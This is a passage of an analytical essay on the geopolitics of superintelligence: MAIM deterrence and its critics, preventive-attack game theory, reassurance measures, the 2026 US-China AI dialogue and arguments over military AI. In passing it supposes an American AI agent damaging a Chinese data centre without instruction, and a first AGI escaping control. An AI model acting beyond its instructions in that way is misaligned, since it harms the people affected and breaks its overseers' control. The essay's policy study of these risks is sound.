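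The power grid is a weak comparison, though. American officials can leave their response vague because everyone would notice a national blackout. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company's computers, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads had risen from 26% to 60% or 90%. Nobody has said which level would justify an attack.

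The objection therefore rules out automated research as the only red line, but not every version of MAIM. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The US government's November rule on remote access shows that officials can define a limit on computing power precisely, although they wrote that limit for their own exporters. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines. However, an earlier line would also prevent much useful and harmless AI, so governments would have more reason to refuse it. A single limit for all countries would also constrain the United States far more than China, because American companies have several times as much compute.

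Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors nobody knows when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary spying can start the process. This is more plausible for China than for the United States, since American laboratories have been easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones.

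### Progress that leaves little trace

Chips and buildings may not show how far a project has got. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), calls compute, chips and data centres the "big three" signs of progress, but argues that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter equally. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. It surprised many American developers and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

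Arnold expects two kinds of error. A government might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. Secrecy and disinformation would make both errors more likely. More intensive spying would help, but spying to monitor a laboratory is hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it.

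Attacks made by mistake weaken deterrence even when they do little damage, because they reduce the benefit of complying. Suppose a state's ordinary AI industry is worth 100 to it, and superintelligence would add 60. If the state races and its rival has a 50% chance of destroying both, racing is worth 0.5 × 160 = 80. Holding back is worth 100, so the state does that. But if the rival also has a 20% chance of mistakenly destroying the ordinary industry of a state that holds back, holding back is worth only 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the state has no reason to prefer it.

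Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their reply depends on the prediction that governments would attack AI projects anyway. If that is right, the reply is a good one, because talks and inspections would make attacks less random. But if governments would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, a policy of standing ready to attack creates a new risk.

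Data centres would still matter if algorithms improved. A leading developer that found a much more efficient method would probably run it on its largest cluster and get further ahead. Algorithmic progress is therefore more likely to hide how close the leader is to superintelligence than who the leader is. Satellites and chip counts would not be enough to judge this, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need inspectors or spies who knew what the computers were doing.

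### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

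Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a related objection in a RAND commentary. They argue that a state that gave up AI development would lose its programme, just as it would after a successful attack, so it might as well keep going. This is right if the demand is to stop all development. In the example above, complying with that demand would be worth nothing to the state, while racing would be worth 80.

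Hendrycks and Khoja answer by demanding less. They would threaten sabotage only over especially risky methods, above all a recursion, and let ordinary development continue. The state in the example then prefers to comply and keep its 100. But this depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence would add 300 instead of 60, racing is worth 0.5 × 400 = 200, and the threat no longer deters the state. Sabotage would need more than a 75% chance of success to do so, or more than 99% if superintelligence would add 9,900. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable when the claim that superintelligence brings world domination is more convincing.

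Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on the more modest claim that MAIM would be useful even if a rival raced regardless. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delay can also matter a great deal in a close race. If China is seven months behind, an attack that delayed only the Americans by eight months would put it ahead. American leaders would then have the same reason to attack Chinese projects, which is roughly what happened in the exercises.

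Given this objection, MAIM cannot be a lasting barrier to superintelligence, but it could still be a useful way to buy time if governments use that time to reach an agreement they can verify rather than to prepare the next round of attacks.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

A government can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate for it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and they would have even more reason to hesitate before firing missiles at American soil. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers would coexist fairly peacefully by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. This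 proposal is almost the opposite of MAIM, and the same two governments could hardly rely on both.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues say that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other almost obsessively, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that finished its superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so each side would have a reason to hurry.

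Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They think states that feared for their survival would attack anyway, and more wildly without an escalation ladder, inspections and regular talks. Starting with limited measures should also give both sides time to negotiate.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that the less escalatory options, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, stop working. MAIM would then depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks wants states to avoid this by leaving their projects vulnerable, but a state that protects its laboratories against theft may unintentionally cause the same problem.

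This is the most damaging objection to MAIM. A nuclear power could credibly threaten attacks such as covert sabotage and limited cyberattacks, but these would mostly delay a large project. A government would be most afraid to launch the attacks that might end the project. Better red lines and inspections would reduce mistakes, but they would not make a missile strike on a nuclear power much safer. This leaves a much weaker version of MAIM, in which states harass each other's most worrying projects and hope that the trouble and expense lead to talks.

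### A laggard with less to lose

A state that is behind may have less reason than the leader to avoid an exchange of attacks, although the word "mutual" in MAIM suggests that their reasons are equally good. Suppose the leader will reach superintelligence in 24 months and the laggard in 31. They attack each other's projects, and the leader loses 12 months while the laggard loses six. They will now finish after 36 and 37 months, so the leader's advantage has shrunk from seven months to one. Even if both lose 12 months, the laggard has another year to steal secrets or improve its defences.

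The leader therefore gains nothing by retaliating in kind unless it can do more damage than it suffers. It may be able to, since better AI should help it attack and defend. Otherwise, it has to threaten something the laggard values more than its AI programme, such as its trade or its armed forces. MAIM then depends on punishment, which brings back the risk of escalation.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such a state might even prefer war if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' models. They see this as another danger of the race and propose inspections and negotiation as the remedy. Delaney suggests a more specific remedy, in which the Chinese government would probably have to offer to slow down as well, because attacking American projects while racing ahead with its own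 would invite escalation.

A state that is behind in AI would gain from damaging the leading state's projects even when they posed no special danger. This makes its threat of sabotage more believable, which helps Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in one respect. But leaders in Washington might then expect sabotage however carefully American companies behaved, so careful behaviour would bring them no protection. Only a deal that restrains both sides, with some way to verify compliance, would solve this problem.

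### What governments have done

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally rejected MAIM. There is also no public evidence that any state has attacked another's AI project to prevent superintelligence, though successful covert sabotage would leave little evidence. The closest thing in practice is the American effort to withhold chips, though in that case the leading country is slowing a rival that is behind.

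The US government also seems to lack a settled policy for responding to attacks on American projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, calls this a "significant gap". It proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan that would tell officials how to respond to theft or sabotage, for example with sanctions, and a shorter public statement that would be deliberately less specific.

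Analysts outside government have continued to discuss attacks. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama. The report considers what a state might do if its rival were about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wants the United States to begin drills in case China pulls ahead. His options include infiltration, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This is one analyst's advice, but it shows that Americans can also imagine the United States falling behind.

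RAND researchers have recommended almost the reverse. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making American AI more resilient, so that rivals would gain less from attacking it and the country could cope with whatever AI a rival built. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, and having both governments promise not to attack each other's progress. Following this advice would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Private companies may protect their data centres anyway, because these can attract other kinds of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take an interest in them simply to harm a rival.

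Chinese officials have begun to describe American AI as a danger. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that in September China's state security minister wrote that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That concern is much narrower than the fear that would make a MAIM warning credible, which is that American superintelligence would end China's independence.

There is now more reason to take such fears seriously, because AI is speeding up research and the American lead is growing. If research became ten times faster, the leader would lose five years of progress at the old pace in a six-month delay, so even sabotage that only caused a delay would achieve more.

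The same acceleration makes MAIM harder to operate. If spies needed three months to confirm that a recursion had begun, a project running at ten times the old speed would have made two and a half years' progress by then. Research agents can also run on the same chips as agents that serve customers, so it is harder to tell from outside what a data centre is for. Automated research is getting closer to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja would draw, yet neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have told the other where it would draw its own.

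## Shifting power, preventive attack and promises of restraint

Sabotaging a rival's AI project is one kind of preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later. Such an attack can make sense even when both states know each other's strength exactly and both would prefer a deal, because the rising state will later have reason to break the deal. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which Powell developed in 2006.

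### Why a rising state cannot simply buy peace

Suppose states A and B divide 100 a year for six years. If they go to war, the winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses 10 by fighting. In the first year, A would have a 50% chance of winning. After that, B grows stronger and A's chance falls to 10%.

Fighting at once is worth 0.5 × 600 − 10 = 290 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole 100 in the first year. After that, 500 remains, and B could expect 0.9 × 500 − 10 = 440 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 60. B can therefore credibly offer at most 160 in total, and A attacks because this is less than 290.

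Both states lose by this, because war is worth 290 to each of them and an equal split of the 600 would give each 300. B would gladly promise that split in the first year. But it would then have to give A at least 200 in later years, when B could get more by fighting than by keeping its promise. B could solve the problem by giving A 230 in the first year, but only 100 is available then.

| Situation | What fighting now is worth to A | The most B can credibly offer | Does A attack? |
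|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 290 | 160 | Yes |
| A's chance of winning falls only to 40% | 290 | 310 | No |
| War costs each side 100 | 200 | 250 | No |
| War now would cost A 100, but a later war would cost B nothing | 200 | 150 | Yes |

A small decline, as in the second row, is not worth a war. Speed matters because a slow decline is a series of small ones. If A's chance fell to 10% over four years, by ten percentage points a year, B could offer enough each year to keep the peace. Steady progress in AI is therefore less dangerous than an intelligence explosion that produces the same final gap in a few months.

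A attacks when its own cost of fighting now and B's cost of fighting later add up to less than 150. If war costs both sides the same, A attacks only when the cost is below 75 each. B's cost matters because a state that would suffer badly in a later war cannot demand as much from its rival.

On this scale, each side might lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states therefore have little reason to fight over a shift in conventional strength or wealth, however steep. AI might be different, as the fourth row shows. If a breakthrough let B disarm A, B would lose almost nothing in a later war, and A would have reason to accept a loss of up to 150 now. That is still far less than 1,000, so A would start an all-out nuclear war only if it expected peace to bring something about as bad, such as its own destruction. A is more likely to look for an attack that it hopes will stay small.

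### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on states that were trying to build nuclear weapons, or that their enemies suspected of it. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork that was producing heavy water for German nuclear research. The plant was working again within months, so the Allies bombed it and later sank a ferry carrying its output. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

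None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Larger powers have been more cautious with rivals that could hit back. President Truman rejected calls for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities before China's first test in 1964 and asked Soviet officials about cooperating, but did not go ahead. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials hinted at a strike but also held back. The stakes in these cases were very high, so the restraint is some evidence that possible retaliation, or even the prospect of a long war, deters preventive attack.

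In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack a programme, or consider attacking it, if they had fought the target state before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policies. China fits all three descriptions from an American point of view, but unlike the targets in the study, it has several hundred nuclear warheads.

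The attacks had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid on Iraq persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme with far more resources than before. An attack on an AI project could also lead the victim to expand its efforts, because its leaders would see that their rival thought the technology was worth a war.

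### How likely is an attack over AI?

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says the AI race would cause a war only if AI made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. He thinks writers on AI have paid too much attention to the first condition.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that estimates of the danger of preventive attack vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on preventive attack by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash to support their own doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical, and that an attack might not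 destroy the rival's programme.

Chinese leaders might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests they could let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage and then try to put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control a private company's AGI.

Other considerations point towards war. Rendall and colleagues recall that the US government risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI was plainly going through an intelligence explosion. AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war. Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might also strike,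 to stop others from getting it.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of preventive attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. People want to win the race because they think it would bring a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of such an advantage would also give rivals a strong reason to attack before the race is over. A government that expects to win safely must therefore believe that the prize is enormous and that its rival either doesn't know this or will do nothing about it. The argument is sound if the expected advantage is decisive, but it has less force against someone who expects a large advantage short of that.

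The risk of an attack looks low for now because neither government seems to hold the beliefs that would justify one. It could rise quickly, since one convincing piece of intelligence about a rival's laboratory might change a leader's mind, and the leader would then have little time to check it.

### The "suicide region"

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of a catastrophe would not make the racers slow down, because the catastrophe would hit both of them whoever caused it.

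Suppose, for example, that controlling the first AGI is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and there is a 50% chance that the first AGI escapes control and does 1,000 worth of damage to each state. A state that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. If it lets its rival deploy first, it can expect −500. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off at 0 if neither did. The possible catastrophe lowers both results by 500, so it cancels out of the comparison. Making it worse would not change the decision, but would widen the range of conditions under which states deploy despite an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

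The result depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that the rival is certain to deploy. If there is instead only a probability *w* that the rival goes ahead when a state waits, waiting is worth −500*w*, which beats −450 as long as *w* is below 90%. If the catastrophe were worth −10,000, waiting would be better until *w* reached 99%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, because the larger it is, the surer a state must be that its rival will deploy before it takes the risk itself. This helps explain why a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Tan's states are already racing, while Abraham and colleagues looked at states that could still choose whether to race. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

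The risk must also be the same whoever deploys. If hurrying to be first raised the risk from 50% to 60%, deploying first would be worth −560, and the state should let its more careful rival win. Finally, the loser must get almost nothing. If the second state could expect 80 instead of 0, the gain from hurrying would shrink from 50 to 10. Tan's proposed remedies are sharing the prize and making developers liable for damage. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser also suggests that coming second would be much better than Tan assumes.

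The model lets states choose only between deploying and waiting. If they could also attack, a state in the example would prefer any attack that reliably stopped its rival and kept its own losses from the attack below 450. Anyone who accepts Tan's assumptions should therefore expect preventive attacks as well as a reckless race.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Each of Mueller's three ways to avert a preventive attack, which are protection, threats and reassurance, has its weaknesses.

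A state can protect its AI projects by hiding and hardening its data centres and by keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Most protection works whatever the rival believes about the state's future behaviour, and spare capacity threatens nobody. But the state has to spend money and accept slower progress in advance. It also has to protect many things, from power stations to researchers, and an attacker can choose whichever one the state neglected. Some attacks, especially cyberattacks, take so few resources that a rival may try them even with a small chance of success. Mueller notes that a state could also protect itself by attacking its rival's weapons first, which could start the war it wanted to avoid.

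Threats can be cheaper, because the United States and China already maintain forces that could do terrible harm to the other country. These forces probably deter a large missile attack on data centres, but they are much less useful against a small or ambiguous attack, to which nobody would expect a nuclear response. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI sector may not deter such an attack, since a country that is behind in AI can gain when both sides' AI sectors are damaged.

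The greatest weakness of threats is the difficulty of attribution, or working out who was responsible. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from a cyberattack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. The attack would be a bad idea if the victim were certain to identify the attacker, but with only a 30% chance of identification, the expected loss is 15 and the attack is worthwhile. Raising the chance above 40% would deter the attacker, whereas doubling the size of the victim's navy might have no effect. A government that retaliates on weak evidence may also hit the wrong country. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage. He regards better attribution as one of the few measures with no obvious drawback.

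A state could reassure rivals that might attack out of fear by sharing technology, letting them see more of what it is doing, or leaving its own AI infrastructure vulnerable, as the proponents of MAIM suggest. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign officials will find words or actions that confirm their suspicions. A state can also stop providing the benefits it promised. He thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on the rival's continued good behavior.

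A government can combine these approaches, but some parts of them conflict. It cannot protect its data centres from attack while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure a rival, and technology it shares to calm a rival may help that rival attack. Mueller more modestly advises the leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI would increase its power. He admits that American officials have little influence over this, because companies exaggerate to attract investors.

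### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest consider the hardest case for reassurance. In their scenario, the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else and could use it to threaten other states' survival, which they call "trampling". They ask how the United States could convince those states in advance that it would not do so. They claim only that foreign governments might fear a decisive advantage enough to attack, not that such an advantage is possible.

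They identify two obstacles to a credible American promise of restraint. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that the promise has to hold when the United States is far stronger than it is today. A fine that would hurt now could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that the people in charge and their intentions may change. Even if Chinese officials trusted one president completely, they would have to worry about the next, and about how having so much power might change either of them.

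Spending money to show good intentions does not reassure a rival. Suppose the United States would lose 50 in a preventive war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 200 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 50 on a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 250, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate. The aggressive government would pay for any gesture that the restrained one would, so a rival learns nothing from seeing it. A costly signal worked in the mineral dispute discussed earlier because the sincere supplier had more to gain than the bluffer, whereas here the insincere government has more to gain.

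A penalty for breaking a promise can work, but in this example it must exceed 200. Damage to a president's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited, and other governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, and add some speculative ones in case those are not enough. The table shows a selection, with the speculative measures in the last three rows.

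| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would refuse to help trample another state | Developers cannot make refusals reliable, and rivals cannot check every model |
| Give Congress a larger say over first strikes and covert action | A president who broke the promise would face more opposition at home | A short or fully automated strike might fall outside the legal definition of armed conflict |
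| Keep many American AI chips in a country outside US control | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | The United States might take them back by force, or no longer need them |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The United States could not use them to strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the rest of the arsenal would have no such limit |
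| Make important American systems shut down if the United States strikes first | Punishment would not depend on anyone's courage | An enemy might fake the evidence that sets it off |

Some of these have partial precedents. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed United Nations sanctions to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them, and Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. In that case strong states were punishing a weaker one, but the United States would have to set up penalties against itself and leave them in force after becoming stronger than every other state. The record on Congress is discouraging, since the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, and several earlier bills to strengthen Congress's role failed.

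A guarantee that made trampling impossible would be the most reassuring, but Patell and Guest find it the least feasible. The US government would have to show that its known AI systems could not or would not help to trample anyone, and that it had no secret ones. Useful scientific discoveries could still lead to new weapons. An AI with reliable restraints might help to build a successor without them, and designing an AI to pass its restraints on to every later generation could make dangerous mistakes impossible to correct. Patell and Guest say that the speculative measures would require the United States to give up so much sovereignty that it is very unlikely to agree to them today.

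They are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, or whether it would use it to trample them. The numbers from the commitment problem support this. Suppose that B will become able to disarm A, and that A would lose 1,000 if B then destroyed it. If B shows restraint, waiting is worth up to 150 to A. A nuclear war now is worth 300 − 1,000 = −700. A should choose the war only if it thinks there is more than an 81% chance that B would destroy it, so even a partly believable promise could be enough to prevent the war. But if A could attack now and lose only 200, with the same chance of winning, it would do so whenever it put the chance of destruction above about 5%. Promises are therefore more likely to prevent an open war than deniable attacks that do the attacker little harm, and a government that relies on promises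 still needs protection.

### The dialogue of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". According to CBS News, both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

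Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The two sides were to share methods of testing AI models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

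BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published a list of these guardrails. The clearest candidate for one is the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

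These agreements commit the two governments to little more than talking and keeping a channel open. No public text obliges either of them to report a particular incident, limit a model or admit an inspector, and neither would face a definite penalty for ignoring the arrangements. In the example of the commitment problem, such agreements would not change A's chances in a later war or what B could credibly offer. On competition, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

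The channel could still prevent an accidental war. Suppose an American AI agent damaged a Chinese data centre without being instructed to. American officials could quickly admit what had happened, and Chinese officials might believe them because the admission would be embarrassing. This would help most when it is hard to tell who caused the damage. But a government that had ordered the damage could make the same claim, so Chinese officials would also want technical evidence. Sharing that evidence might expose secrets about the model, and the two governments have not announced any requirement to share it.

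### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leading developer could also reassure others, and make its own systems safer, by slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). He argues that slowing down in the United States depends on keeping a lead over China. On this view, a seven-month lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety and still be ahead, while a one-month lead would leave it hardly any time to use. Strict chip controls would therefore help with safety as well as competition, because they slow China down.

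Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024, when he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting an American safety regime or overthrow it at an acceptable cost. They say he also assumes that Washington would want such a regime, while the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

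Some of these objections apply less to Amodei's argument, which requires only a lead large enough to allow a slowdown and has already led to a delay. But how long a company can slow down depends on its lead over its nearest rival. The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, yet Anthropic may be only weeks ahead of OpenAI and Google, or behind them. Chip controls don't hold back American rivals, but rules that bound all American developers would let them slow down together.

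The commitment problem creates a more basic difficulty. A larger lead gives the leading country more time to spend on safety, but it also gives rivals more reason to fear what comes next. China also has more reason to race if its leaders believe that the United States is trying to stay permanently ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. They would start with joint research on safety, so that whoever develops advanced AI first is more likely to know how to keep control of it.

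How the leader uses its lead therefore matters a great deal. If American companies delay new products but continue their research in secret, the gap stays the same and Chinese officials have no reason to feel safer. If they slow the research itself and let rivals verify this, the gap shrinks. A verified slowdown would be a better signal than the gestures that Patell and Guest reject, because a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would be giving up the advantage it needed. But slowing research would also use up the lead that, in Amodei's argument, makes slowing down possible, so a long slowdown would need China to slow down too.

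## The case against treating AI mainly as an ethical question

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, never expected China or any other rival to slow its development of AI. In the spring of 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of more advanced AI. That July, in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for The New York Times, Karp (2023) called a halt misguided and warned that adversaries would carry on while Americans debated. *The Technological Republic* (2025), which Karp wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, made the case at book length. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, where it had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

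### The argument in its strongest form

Karp and Zamiska think that people who feel sure they are morally right often stop thinking about power. In an extract published by Semafor, they complain that such people avoid the "more distasteful and fundamental question of relative power". Their argument against this habit has four premises:

1. Rival states will build AI weapons whether or not the United States does.
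2. When states' interests clash, being in the right does not protect the weaker one.
3. Lasting peace often depends on a credible threat of war, and in this century the force behind that threat will depend on software.
4. The American armed forces cannot get the best software unless Silicon Valley's engineers agree to build it.

If all four are true, AI weapons will exist even if an engineer refuses military work, and the refusal only makes it more likely that other states will have the better ones.

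In a longer extract, Karp and Zamiska give examples of such refusals. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used software to analyse reconnaissance images, and the company withdrew. The next year, Microsoft employees objected to supplying headsets to soldiers, but Microsoft kept the contract. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until early 2024. Karp and Zamiska add that engineers who oppose military work enjoy a peace that depends on the military's threat of force.

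The argument is itself partly moral. Karp and Zamiska say that engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country, and *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's 22-point summary, says they owe the country a "moral debt". In his 2023 essay, Karp also accepted that fears about AI were "not unjustified". He asked for guardrails on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control, and thought that policing chatbots' language distracted people from such dangers. The 22 points include no call for guardrails.

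The summary allows for disagreement about war. Its seventh point holds that Marines who request improved rifles or software should get them, while the country continues to debate whether to send those Marines abroad. Under this division, engineers supply the tools and citizens decide on their use. The division is harder to maintain for AI than for rifles, because the engineers' design may determine whether a person has to approve each target.

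### Will rivals build AI weapons regardless?

Rivals are certainly building such weapons. A sympathetic writer in Quillette (2025) says that Beijing and Moscow "built drone armies" while Silicon Valley made "fun apps". But the first premise also implies that American restraint would not change what rivals do. Yet Karp and Zamiska expect American strength to constrain those rivals. A government that responds to threats can presumably also respond to offers, such as a promise to limit a weapon as long as that government does the same. The premise is therefore a much stronger reason against giving up a weapon unilaterally than against a mutual limit.

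The history of arms control supports this distinction. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets secretly expanded their programme. By contrast, a 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its weapons, and nearly 2,700 missiles were eliminated. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US government withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

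Software is much harder to inspect than missiles, which is a better reason for Karp and Zamiska's pessimism than their remark that adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates". Yet the United States did not clearly lose by giving up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union secretly kept them. The Soviet government could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent.

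### What difference an engineer makes

After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work, and Palantir became one of the main suppliers. The employees' protest changed who built the system more than whether it was built. If Google's engineers would have made a system worth 100 to the armed forces, and their replacements made one worth 90, the refusal reduced the system's value by 10. The loss would be far larger if every capable company refused, but Karp and Zamiska themselves noted in 2025 that pockets of support for defence work had appeared, and OpenAI had already dropped its ban.

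Money may have been a bigger constraint than engineers' reluctance. Karp and Zamiska point out that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its proposed budget. At that level of spending, it would get little AI even from willing engineers.

The ease of replacing people also weakens the protesters' case, if their aim was to prevent the weapon. But some engineers may want only to avoid building it themselves. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job researching it. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their responsibility for outcomes. An engineer can accept all four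 of Karp and Zamiska's premises and still refuse for this reason. Karp and Zamiska can answer that an engineer who lives under military protection has a duty to share the burden, but that answer relies on fairness, which is also a moral consideration.

### What Schelling supports

Karp and Zamiska take as an epigraph Schelling's line that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and they praise his "unsentimental disentanglement of the moral from the strategic". Schelling did analyse threats without first asking whether they were just, but explaining how threats work does not show that anyone ought to make them. A criminologist can explain why extortion works without recommending it, and Schelling called the diplomacy of violence "vicious" in the passage they quote. They can derive an engineer's obligation from his theory only by adding the separate moral claim about what engineers owe their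 country.

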